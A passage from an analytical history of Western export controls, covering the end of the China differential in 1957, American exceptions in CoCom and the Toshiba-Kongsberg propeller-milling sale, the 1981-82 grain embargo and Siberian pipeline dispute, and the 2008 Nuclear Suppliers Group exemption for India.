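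Japan had particular grievances. China was withholding coal and iron ore to make Tokyo drop the controls. The Japanese also believed that other countries were evading rules that Japan followed. In *Telegram 1244 from Geneva*, the American diplomat Johnson reported the Japanese ambassador's complaint that Western Europeans were selling restricted goods to China through Soviet-bloc countries, while Japan was practically shut out of this trade.

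### How much China stood to gain

The CIA completed its estimate in mid-June, about two weeks after Lloyd's announcement. It expected the end of the controls to let China import between $35 million and $190 million more a year from the non-communist world. The range is wide because the agency did not know how far controls would fall, and so added up the effects of several possible changes:

| Change | Possible gain to China per year |
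|---|---|
| CHINCOM controls fall to the CoCom level | $35 million |
| Western ships may also carry refined petroleum products to China | $30 million |
| China lifts its own restrictions on trade with Japan | $50 million |
| The United States relaxes its embargo to the level it applied to the Soviet bloc | $75 million |
| Total | $190 million |

The first $35 million consisted of savings. China could bring in crude oil and other goods by sea instead of overland, and would no longer have to pay smugglers' premiums. It had also been buying rubber in more expensive markets outside CHINCOM's control to put pressure on the members, and could now stop. The CIA did not think the change would give China many goods that it could not already get by roundabout routes.

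The American share of the estimate consisted of $50 million in sales to the United States and $25 million in money sent home by overseas Chinese. Since Washington kept its embargo, China could gain at most $115 million from the allies' decision, on the CIA's figures. That equals 28 per cent of China's recorded imports from the non-communist world in 1956, while the low estimate equals about 9 per cent.

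British exporters at first gained less than they had hoped. According to Hansard, a trade minister told Parliament in June 1958 that exports to China had recently risen, but sales of the formerly embargoed goods had not. The minister thought orders from a Chinese purchasing mission might improve the figures later in the year.

### Did Britain cause the others to move?

Most members wanted looser controls well before Britain acted. DeLany told his superior that France had planned to call a meeting about the differential in September 1955 (*Memorandum From the Deputy Director for Operations, International Cooperation Administration (DeLany)*). The Japanese ambassador and a Belgian ambassador raised the matter with Johnson at about the same time. In March 1957 Kalijarvi expected a majority of the members to keep up the pressure. France's proposal of 7 May would have ended the differential by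 May 1958 without any country having to depart from the agreed controls on its own.

But the allies that wanted a change did not all insist on getting all of it. On 23 May most of the other 13 allies accepted the compromise. A British political correspondent had expected them to refuse to give ground, as Britain would, according to a London dispatch of 22 May in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (*Trade With China*, 1957). France and West Germany neither refused the compromise nor reserved their positions, although both objected to the differential on principle. If Britain had accepted it too, the allies would probably have kept some special controls on China for a while.

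Britain's decision left its allies little reason to keep the stricter controls on China. If British firms could sell China a truck or a generator, the main effect of a Belgian refusal to sell a similar one would be that Belgium lost the order. This would explain why the allies then freed the same goods as Britain and kept their shared controls on the whole communist bloc. But many of them had wanted a single list for China and the Soviet Union all along, which would explain it equally well.

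The vote of 23 May is therefore the best evidence that Britain made a difference. Lloyd's remark that the others were waiting for Britain also suggests this, though as a foreign secretary defending a break with Washington, he had reason to predict that others would follow. Britain probably brought forward a change that was already coming and made it more complete. It ended the differential five to eleven months ahead of France's timetable. Norway needed hardly any persuading. Britain's example had some influence on Japan's decision, but Kishi's visit suggests that American tolerance mattered too.

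The case also shows that a leading country cannot always secure its allies' cooperation by bearing costs itself. Martin's research on sanctions found more cooperation when the leading country took measures that were costly to itself. The United States had given up all its trade with China but could not hold its allies to a much milder embargo, because they no longer accepted the reason for treating China differently.

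### The dispute's effects on Washington

The quarrel passed quickly in public. President Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan thanked him for those remarks and noted with relief that the disagreement had caused little trouble in Congress or the press.

Resentment lingered, however, and affected the next argument about controls. By early 1958 Britain was asking for drastic cuts to the list for the whole communist bloc. At a National Security Council meeting on 27 February, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged a more liberal position than either the State or the Defense Department had proposed (National Security Council, 1958). He reminded the council that the fight over the differential had caused bitterness, particularly among the British. He said they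 had blamed Washington for their tiny trade with China, but it was still small even without the differential, so they would now have to blame the Chinese.

Dulles feared that another isolated stand would seriously damage relations with the NATO allies. He also doubted that trade controls did much to weaken Soviet military power, and expected an American recession to make allies more eager for Soviet-bloc customers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that further loosening of the controls would help the bloc's military build-up. Nevertheless, the allies' own loosening helped persuade the council that liberalising the controls would serve American interests and make agreement with the allies easier. The council wanted to keep controls on munitions, atomic energy items, goods with a clear military use and advanced technology that the bloc did not have.

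The US embargo on China also caused more friction once the allies had dropped the differential. It applied to foreign companies under American control, so Ford's Canadian subsidiary could not sell cars to China without the US Treasury's permission. A Chinese request for a bid on 1,000 cars made this a political issue in Canada, where unemployment was a concern. Kearns observed that the allies had no grounds to object while the embargo affected only American trade. Now it denied companies in Canada, Japan and Britain business that their own countries' laws allowed. Kearns recommended that the US government reconsider how it applied the rules abroad.

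CoCom survived the dispute, and its members later agreed to treat China more strictly again. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, describes a new differential in the late 1960s, which covered 42 items and was intended to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme. The members formally abolished CHINCOM only in January 1972, after President Nixon lifted the American embargo.

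## American exceptions and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale in CoCom

In 1957 America's allies relaxed their controls on China while the United States kept its own, but by the 1970s the United States was asking CoCom for more exceptions than any other member. It made these requests openly, and any member government could veto them. In 1987, by contrast, CoCom had to deal with embargoed machine tools that companies in Japan and Norway had already sold to the Soviet Union. The two countries' governments had licensed the sales without knowing what the machines could do.

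### The American share of exceptions

The value of the exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. The embargo list was only seven items shorter in 1976 than in 1969, so members were loosening the embargo mainly by approving individual sales.

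| Year | All requests | American requests | American share | Other members' requests rejected | American requests rejected | Value of all approved exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 41% | 12 | 0 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 44% | 22 | 0 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 43% | 36 | 0 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 39% | 31 | 0 | $214 million |

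American requests also succeeded more often. CoCom approved 95 per cent of them in 1976, compared with 75 per cent of the other members' requests. The rest were rejected, withdrawn or undecided. The United States received almost half of all approvals between 1971 and 1976. Its share by value was smaller, at 44 per cent in 1976 and 26 per cent in 1977.

The counts for 1974 to 1977 do not support the claim that the United States consistently submitted a majority of the requests, which appears in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 chapter by an American expert panel. No similar country-by-country count is available for the other members, but Gong found that in 1976 France asked to sell computers to China in five cases and Britain in one.

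The large American share of requests may have had causes other than lax policy. Computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions in each year from 1974 to 1977, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. American companies may also have been more careful to ask for approval. The National Academies panel thought that when it was unclear whether CoCom controlled a product, American firms tended to apply for approval or turn down the order, while foreign firms were more likely to ship.

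### Did the exceptions teach allies to bargain?

Many Europeans thought the United States was hypocritical. It lectured them about trading with the enemy, yet it submitted more exception requests than any other member and raised nearly all the objections to theirs. It was also slow to decide on requests. The General Accounting Office examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its position more often and for longer than other members. Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected the United States of holding up their sales to help American competitors. The National Academies panel looked for evidence, including on visits to Europe and Asia, that Washington used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, but found none.

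A reversal by President Carter caused particular confusion. In July 1978 he refused the American company Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he changed his mind in April 1979. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that such changes did not help CoCom to function. Some Europeans suspected that the US government had delayed the licence until foreign competitors gave up, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that a French firm eventually won the contract.

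Computer sales to China provide more direct evidence that partners adjusted to American behaviour. Gong reports that in the late 1970s the Japanese government complained that the United States and Britain were putting diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures. It decided to accept this calmly and seek flexibility, while still appealing to others to follow the rules. In February 1979 the State Department approved a policy under which allies would discuss sensitive sales to China privately with Washington and avoid raising special arrangements for China in CoCom.

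But the allies had wanted to trade long before these American decisions. They had used exceptions heavily in 1956, when the United States sold China nothing. *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, also by the Office of Technology Assessment, notes that trade with the East had always mattered more to Western Europe and Japan than to the United States. The allies' sales also did not simply follow America's. Between 1976 and 1977, the value of approved American exceptions fell from $71 million to $55 million, while the other members' total rose from $91 million to $159 million. Two years are too few to establish a trend, but the American requests probably gave the allies an argument for sales they already wanted to make.

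### No exceptions after Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions for Soviet buyers. But according to *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* (1982), a set of internal US discussion papers, the American proposal of March 1980 contained escape clauses. One covered goods that protected Western access to vital commodities, such as a computer to regulate the flow of gas through a Soviet pipeline. The members followed the policy in practice but never recorded a formal agreement.

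The United States could enforce the policy within CoCom by vetoing every request, but it relied on the allies to respect its objections, and they did so unevenly. By September 1982, during the dispute over American pipeline sanctions, Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands were protesting that the United States objected to every sale to the Soviet Union and Poland, however minor. Other governments had licensed several of these sales anyway. In August 1982, France approved the sale of telephone switching equipment to the Soviet Union without submitting the case to CoCom. The allies were even less willing to restrict goods outside the CoCom list. In 1980, French and West German firms took over sales of steel mill and aluminium smelter equipment that the United States had forbidden American companies to make.

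Cooperation improved in other ways. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. By 1985 its members had added robotics, software, chipmaking equipment and certain machine tools to the control list. They had also ended a ten-year dispute over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful models. The National Academies panel thought the United States could rely on CoCom with much more confidence than a few years earlier.

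The tougher policy did not apply to China. In March 1980 the United States proposed that CoCom treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, partly in response to the invasion. Gong reports that Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed, while France asked for more discussion and for approval of three sales to China that American reservations had delayed. The prospect of more business with China may have made the allies more willing to accept stricter controls on the Soviet Union.

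### The sale to the Leningrad shipyard

While diplomats argued over exceptions, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba Corporation, was negotiating a sale for which it never requested an exception. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, traces the deal to an approach by a Soviet trade agency in autumn 1979. The agency wanted machines that could cut ship propellers and asked for controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker.

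A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and a numerical controller is the computer that guides it. An axis is a direction in which the tool or the metal can move or turn. Moving along several axes at once lets the machine cut complicated curves, such as those of a propeller blade. CoCom members needed special permission to sell the Soviet Union controllers for more than two axes at once. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four machines that used nine, for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981 to supply the controllers.

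Both companies obtained licences by claiming to export less capable products. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a different model, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controller was for a simpler machine. Customs officers in neither country could check such claims against the equipment, and the authorities relied largely on the companies' paperwork. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

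Toshiba Machine decided to cheat less because of American exceptions than because a French rival had apparently filled a Soviet order that Toshiba Machine refused in the mid-1970s. When the Soviet buyers returned, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to a Toshiba report described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Toshiba had an interest in pointing to a French precedent, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that its investigators also reached an embarrassing conclusion, that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sales.

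Kongsberg's motives were more closely connected to resentment of the United States. Wicken explains that the company's computer division was near bankruptcy and specialised in advanced controllers, which CoCom's rules barred it from selling in the East. Many European engineers and businessmen also saw the rules as protection for American industry. A Norwegian engineering magazine complained that American products could be sold almost freely in the Soviet Union, while Norwegian computers had to be slowed down to qualify.

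American exceptions may have encouraged this attitude, but the cheating continued after they stopped. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, both when exceptions were common and when Washington was vetoing them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, the police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

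### How much quieter were the submarines?

Submarines depend on being hard to hear, and a badly shaped propeller is noisy. Some American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level, and that restoring the West's ability to detect them could cost $30 billion. King's College London puts the alleged damage to the US Navy at $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to measure it.

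The dates cast doubt on the larger claims about the sale's effect. Toshiba Machine had installed only two of the machines by December 1983, but Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that their noise fell by half every three years. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years even without Toshiba's machines. The Oscar class, which Norway's defence chief counted among the quieter new submarines, appeared in 1981. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on the spy John Walker, who had passed naval secrets to Moscow for 17 years.

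Propellers were also only one source of noise, and Wicken reads the public evidence as showing that machinery was the main one. American manufacturers still did much of the work on submarine propellers by hand. Norwegian and American experts thought Soviet workers could make quiet propellers by hand too, but only slowly. The imported machines probably mattered most because they let the Soviet navy make good propellers faster for a fleet of about 300 submarines. Toshiba argued in its defence that the Soviet Union already had French propeller-making equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba*. Much of the evidence on submarine noise was secret, so outsiders could not settle the question.

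### Why Japan and Norway tightened their controls

Neither Japan nor Norway acted quickly when it first heard about the sales. In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it. MITI took the companies' denials at face value, according to The Christian Science Monitor. American officials took detailed evidence to Tokyo a year later, but Japan began a full investigation only after the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart. Norway learned of the allegations in January 1987 and was also sceptical. Its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that earlier American accusations had proved unfounded.

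The affair became public in March 1987, and the reforms followed within months. The chronology in Peterson's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) shows how much changed by September:

| | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Action against companies | Barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and the trading house C. Itoh from selling it machine tools for three months | Kongsberg's trading subsidiary closed |
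| Maximum prison sentence | Raised from three years to five | Five years under a planned new law |
| Time limit for prosecution | Extended to five years | Ten years under the planned law, up from two |
| Staffing | Licensing officers increased from 10 to 15, and examiners in MITI's export control office to 63 | Four new licensing officers and five to ten customs specialists recommended |
| Other changes | Weekly review of the most sensitive exports | Controls on services and technology, and random checks of companies |

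King's College London estimates that the one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine more than $100 million, several times what it had earned from the two sales. The courts could do less because time limits on prosecution ran out. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that Toshiba Machine and two executives were convicted only over later supplies of parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the original sales had passed. In Norway, the two-year limit expired in June 1987, by which time police had charged only one of eight suspects.

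American pressure best explains the timing. In June the Pentagon stopped awarding new contracts to Toshiba and Kongsberg, and in July Kongsberg lost its automatic licence to buy advanced American technology. Members of Congress wanted import bans and compensation from Japan and Norway. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, wrote to President Reagan promising a stricter law, and Holst went to Washington to lobby Congress. Police collected 10,000 pages of documents, partly, in Wicken's view, to convince the Americans that Norway could handle the case itself.

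Embarrassment is harder to separate from pressure, because the publicity and the threats came at the same time. Toshiba Corporation's two most senior executives resigned, and Japan's prime minister accused Toshiba Machine of betraying the country. Brundtland's government had to explain why a company it owned had helped arm the Soviet Union, a neighbour that Norway's forces were preparing to fight.

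A shared view of the Soviet threat helps explain why both governments accepted that the sales were wrong and agreed to work with the United States on detecting submarines. Holst's government argued that any military damage would hurt Norway as well as the United States. But despite this shared view, both countries had run weak control systems and been slow to investigate. Its effect on cooperation was also limited. Norway refused to accept that an ally could punish its companies or demand compensation, and MITI kept most of its authority over Japanese exports even though the new law gave the foreign ministry a say. Still, Japan's improved controls seem to have outlasted the crisis. Nearly three years later, the National Academies described them as far more rigorous than before.

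The State Department feared that compulsory sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce their controls more strictly and to shorten the list, partly to dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. Congress still imposed them in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. For three years, the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and excluded their parent companies from US government contracts, with some exemptions.

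The allies had accepted stricter enforcement, but they still wanted to sell more. In the summer of 1988, when about half the Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Britain led the allies in asking Washington to relax its ban on exceptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush's Plate*.

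## The end of the grain embargo and the Siberian pipeline dispute, 1981–1982

In April 1981 President Reagan ended an embargo that had cost American farmers grain sales to the Soviet Union. Fourteen months later he tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies could therefore complain that Washington had imposed a larger burden on their exporters than the one it had lifted from its own.

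### Lifting the grain embargo

President Carter imposed the embargo in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A 1975 agreement let the Soviet Union buy 8 million tonnes of American grain a year without special consultations, and Carter blocked only sales above that amount. Moscow turned to Argentina, Australia and Canada. White House papers from July 1982, in the Reagan Library's *Grain Embargo Eastern Europe*, show that the American share of Soviet grain imports fell from a peak of over 70 per cent to about 40 per cent and did not recover when the embargo ended.

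Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981, as he had promised during his election campaign. Alexander Haig, his secretary of state, later wrote in a memoir excerpted in Time's *Alexander Haig* that the administration had misused its strongest economic leverage. Washington did not consult the countries that had supported the embargo. According to a contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, some grain producers, such as France, had wanted to resume sales anyway. But senior State Department officials feared that the lack of consultation would weaken a trade embargo they were planning with the allies in case Moscow intervened in Poland.

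At a National Security Council meeting on 6 July 1981, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Reagan wondered whether the United States would seem hypocritical if it asked its own people and its allies for sacrifices without taking a strong position itself. According to the department's minutes for 9 July, Haig argued against pressing the allies to stop the pipeline, saying this would be inconsistent because ending the grain embargo had freed three-quarters of American trade with the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, replied that leadership meant deciding what was needed rather than adding up the allies' opinions.

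### What each side stood to lose

The pipeline would run about 3,000 miles from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to the West European network. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that it was due to deliver 40 billion cubic metres a year, starting in 1984. West Germany agreed to buy 10.5 billion a year and France 8 billion, both for 25 years.

European companies expected to build much of the pipeline's equipment. *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (Dziggel, 2016) lists contracts worth $940 million for Mannesmann of West Germany and Creusot-Loire of France, and $560 million for Nuovo Pignone of Italy. These were for compressors, which keep gas moving along a pipeline, and the turbines that drive them. Unemployment in Western Europe was close to 10 per cent, the highest since the Second World War. The supplier AEG-Kanis had a $265 million turbine order,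 and its West German parent company was near bankruptcy.

European governments also wanted the gas itself, so that they could depend less on oil from the Middle East and on gas from Algeria and Libya. They expected Soviet gas to meet about 30 per cent of their gas needs by 1990 but only about 5 per cent of their total energy needs, according to a Time article in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline*, a collection of press reports. Critics in Washington feared that even this much Soviet gas would let Moscow threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis.

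American companies also lost business. General Electric had planned to supply $175 million of rotors and other turbine parts, and Caterpillar had an $80 million order for machines to lay other Soviet pipelines. An American official estimated recent lost sales at about $500 million. But American farmers sold the Soviet Union $3.2 billion worth of grain in the year to mid-1982, more than twice the value of the European compressor contracts.

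### From the Polish crisis to European defiance

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union, and on 29 December he announced sanctions that stopped American companies from selling the Soviets equipment for transporting and refining oil and gas. He also postponed talks on a new long-term grain agreement, but grain sales continued.

Some allies offered limited support. West Germany promised not to undermine the American sanctions, but its economics minister told the cabinet that the promise covered only new contracts and those led by an American company, which left the West German compressor contract unaffected. In February 1982 Japan's export-import bank let the Japanese company Komatsu complete a sale of pipelaying machines similar to those Caterpillar could no longer sell.

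In March Reagan sent James Buckley, an under secretary of state, to Europe. Buckley's main task was to persuade the allies to restrict loans to Moscow, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*. At a summit in Versailles in early June, the European governments agreed to limit subsidised credit. American officials had said that such an agreement would make further action against the pipeline unnecessary.

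On 18 June Reagan nevertheless extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. Haig, who opposed the extension, missed the decisive meeting. In Time's excerpt from his memoir, he writes that William Clark, the national security adviser, put only the strongest option before the president. The allies had made a concession over credit that was supposed to prevent this measure, so the extension gave them a more immediate reason than the end of the grain embargo to doubt American assurances.

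The extension applied American export controls outside the United States, much as the later foreign direct product rule did. One target was Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that could make General Electric's rotors under licence and so replace the embargoed American ones. The licence contracts required foreign companies to follow American export rules when selling the products to third countries. European governments argued that Washington could not use these terms to control companies on their territory, especially when those companies had already signed contracts with Moscow.

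Britain and France used their own laws to overrule the American order. On 3 August the British trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to direct four companies, including John Brown Engineering, to honour their Soviet contracts. France used a 1959 law that let the government requisition a company's services for national needs. Its industry ministry ordered Dresser France to deliver its compressors, although the company's American parent had told it to stop work.

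| Company | Order | What its government did | What the United States did after the first shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | 21 compressors | Ordered delivery under the 1959 law | Cut it off from all American goods, services and technology |
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Ordered delivery under the 1980 Act | Cut it off from American oil and gas equipment and technology |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 57 turbines and 57 compressors | Announced that Italy would honour the contracts | Imposed the same limited penalty as on John Brown |
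| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 47 turbines | Chancellor Schmidt promised to stick to the agreements | Imposed the same limited penalty as on John Brown |

The administration deliberately imposed lighter penalties for the later shipments. On 31 August, four senior officials, including George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as secretary of state, advised Reagan to soften the punishment. The threat of losing all American supplies had not stopped Dresser France, and carrying it out against each company would have deepened the quarrel with four allied governments.

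### How much did the grain argument matter?

The allies raised grain directly with American officials. During Buckley's visit to Paris in March 1982, French officials called American grain sales very important to the question of how the allies should share the burden. According to an American cable in the Reagan Library's *Pipeline*, Jean-Claude Paye, the French foreign ministry's economic director, suggested that the sales had given Moscow leverage over Washington. But the exchange was brief, in a three-hour meeting devoted mainly to credit. The French officials said much more about their lending commitments, exports and wish to diversify energy supplies.

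By July the European Community was "extremely critical" of the grain sales, according to a paper that White House staff sent to Reagan. The paper judged that the Europeans were using grain as a debating point and cared little about the sales themselves. It predicted that ending the grain agreement would not change their attitude to sanctions. The paper also stressed how much a new agreement would help American farmers, and may have played down the European complaint for that reason. Yet it warned that negotiating a new agreement could lead the allies to refuse further sanctions or reverse existing ones.

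Some senior officials took the inconsistency seriously. According to the minutes of the National Security Council meeting of 16 July 1982, Shultz thought that negotiating a new grain agreement would be inconsistent with the sanctions. Reagan said that he had never tied grain to Poland, although his staff's paper listed the postponed grain talks among his sanctions over Poland. Weinberger then objected even to extending the old agreement. Richard Pipes, a Soviet specialist on the council's staff, warned that presenting an extension as a reward for Polish concessions would invite charges of hypocrisy and encourage the Europeans to relax their own sanctions. At the end of July, Reagan extended the existing agreement for a year.

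The European Community's formal protest in August objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty, saying that the American rules broke international law by extending American jurisdiction abroad. It also complained of economic hardship for European companies. At the National Security Council's meeting of 6 August, officials discussed penalties, contracts and European questions about how Washington would react if other countries applied their sanctions to American companies. The officials spent more time on the legal dispute than on grain, which the minutes do not mention. However, the minutes are American summaries and may omit complaints that the allies made elsewhere.

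The allies already had good reasons to build the pipeline before Reagan ended the grain embargo. Haig told the council in July 1981 that the project was three years along and that Schmidt had publicly committed himself to it. French and West German firms had taken over Soviet business from American companies in 1980, while the embargo was in force. Ending the embargo removed the kind of costly commitment that Martin associates with greater cooperation, but keeping it would probably not have persuaded the allies to abandon the pipeline.

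West Germany also had an older grievance. In 1962 the United States asked its allies not to sell the Soviet Union large steel pipes for an oil pipeline. The West German government stopped three companies from fulfilling contracts worth $28 million, while Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden continued to supply pipe. Angela Stent, a historian of West German–Soviet relations, told The Wall Street Journal in 1982 that the Germans kept returning to this episode and did not want to lose business to their allies again. They resented having sacrificed more than their allies, but that resentment had begun almost two decades before Reagan lifted the grain embargo.

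Resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union gave the allies a useful argument but were probably a minor cause of their defiance. The sales made American demands look unfair, a complaint that returned in 2026 during the dispute over the MATCH Act. They also divided Reagan's advisers before the demands reached Europe. The allies wanted the pipeline because of jobs, energy supplies and existing contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher's government, which did not plan to buy the gas, openly resisted because the United States tried to control European companies.

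### Did grain weaken the Soviet Union?

American officials and their supporters argued that grain sales cost the Soviet Union hard currency (money such as dollars that it could spend on Western goods), while the pipeline would earn it hard currency for decades. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* (1982) added that the United States could halt grain deliveries at short notice, whereas a finished pipeline would be permanent and give Moscow the leverage. The think tank still considered a grain embargo desirable.

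Buying grain cost the Soviet Union money, whereas the pipeline would earn it money. The country was spending about $12 billion a year on agricultural imports. Estimates of what the new gas would earn ranged from $4 billion or $5 billion a year in The New York Times to the $20 billion that Weinberger mentioned in July 1981. Even the lowest figure exceeded what Moscow paid for American grain. European banks were also financing the equipment at interest rates of about 8 per cent, when commercial loans cost about 15 per cent. The American case for restricting cheap credit was therefore stronger than the comparison with grain alone would suggest.

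But spending hard currency on imports can still help the buyer. Some experts cited by Time believed that the Soviet Union would have had to spend even more hard currency to grow the same amount of grain itself. If they were right, buying it abroad left Moscow with more money for other purposes, including its armed forces.

The hard-currency argument also fitted badly with the administration's other defence of the grain sales, that an embargo was pointless because Moscow could buy elsewhere. If Argentina and Canada would have supplied the same grain at a similar price, the Soviet Union would have spent its hard currency anyway, so American sales drained nothing extra. An embargo would have hurt if they could not have supplied it. Clark's July 1982 memo to Reagan suggested that other suppliers could not fill the gap. It estimated that the Soviet Union would need to import 40 million to 50 million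 tonnes over the next year but could get only 30 million from countries other than the United States. A complete American embargo might therefore have left it 10 million to 20 million tonnes short.

In Paris, Buckley's team had a better answer to the complaint about burden-sharing. It said that American companies had given up large sales of industrial equipment, and that if credit restrictions left Moscow short of hard currency, Moscow would probably buy less grain from American farmers. But the lost grain sales were uncertain, whereas European companies would lose contracts they had already signed.

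### The settlement of November 1982

By autumn the sanctions were causing more trouble for the alliance than for the pipeline. The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, but a CIA official told the National Security Council in August that Moscow could deliver the contracted gas on schedule by using other fields and equipment. Shultz thought the sanctions had caused some delay and focused the allies' attention, but he expected the Soviet Union to finish the line. He wanted the sanctions lifted before then, because otherwise they would look like a failure.

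Shultz negotiated a common policy with the allies, which the National Security Council discussed on 9 November 1982. The main terms were:

- **Energy:** the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternative supplies. Contracts already signed were unaffected.
- **Credit:** they would review their lending to the Soviet Union and try to bring their policies into line.
- **Technology:** they would strengthen CoCom's controls and study whether to restrict other advanced technology, including oil and gas equipment.

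Weinberger said that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, this was mostly an agreement to consider an agreement. Work on CoCom was already under way, and the industrial countries had reached a separate agreement on export credit by August. Weinberger also argued that the allies would not have moved at all without the pain of the sanctions. That may be true of the pause in gas contracts, but it is less convincing for credit, because the allies had made concessions on it before Reagan extended the sanctions.

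Reagan announced the agreement on 13 November and lifted both the December and the June sanctions, although older American controls on equipment for finding and producing oil and gas remained. In a letter to Thatcher the day before, he called the agreement a victory for the alliance and said he expected concrete results within a few months. Neither the letter nor the minutes of 9 November mention grain. The allies resumed cooperation while American grain sales continued, which is further evidence that the sales had not been the main obstacle.

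The United States refused to include a joint study of extraterritorial controls in the agreement, so the legal dispute remained unresolved. Cooperation on the CoCom lists went better, and by 1985 the members had agreed to control several more technologies.

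## Nuclear trade with India and the export of large drones

When a regime's guidelines discourage a sale, a member government that wants to make it can ask the other members to change the guidelines or decide for itself that they already allow the sale. The United States did the first in 2008 so that India could buy nuclear technology, and the second in 2020 so that American companies could sell more large military drones.

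### The rule that kept India out

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, breaking its promise to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes. Several suppliers then cut their exports to India. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members would sell reactors, fuel and most other nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of its entire nuclear programme.

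India had nuclear weapons, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India had not signed the treaty and would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. The 1992 rule therefore barred India from nearly all nuclear trade, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains.

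In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would cooperate fully on civilian nuclear energy. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which permitted this but made American sales conditional on the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the administration could not ignore the group's guidelines. The two governments completed their agreement in July 2007. On 1 August 2008 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a plan to inspect India's civilian nuclear facilities, which left the group's consent as the main obstacle abroad.

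### How the group agreed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group met on 21 and 22 August 2008 to consider an exemption for India but failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, according to *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*. They wanted nuclear trade to stop if India tested another bomb, and they wanted to bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. India insisted on a "clean" exemption without such conditions. France, Russia and Britain, which hoped for Indian business, strongly supported it, according to The Diplomat's *Can India Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015).

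The members met again on 4 September. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied foreign officials by telephone during the talks. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, confirmed she had spoken to Bush about the exemption that day. The meeting ran a day over schedule, and in the end only Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were openly holding out. China had also tried privately to block the exemption, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog.

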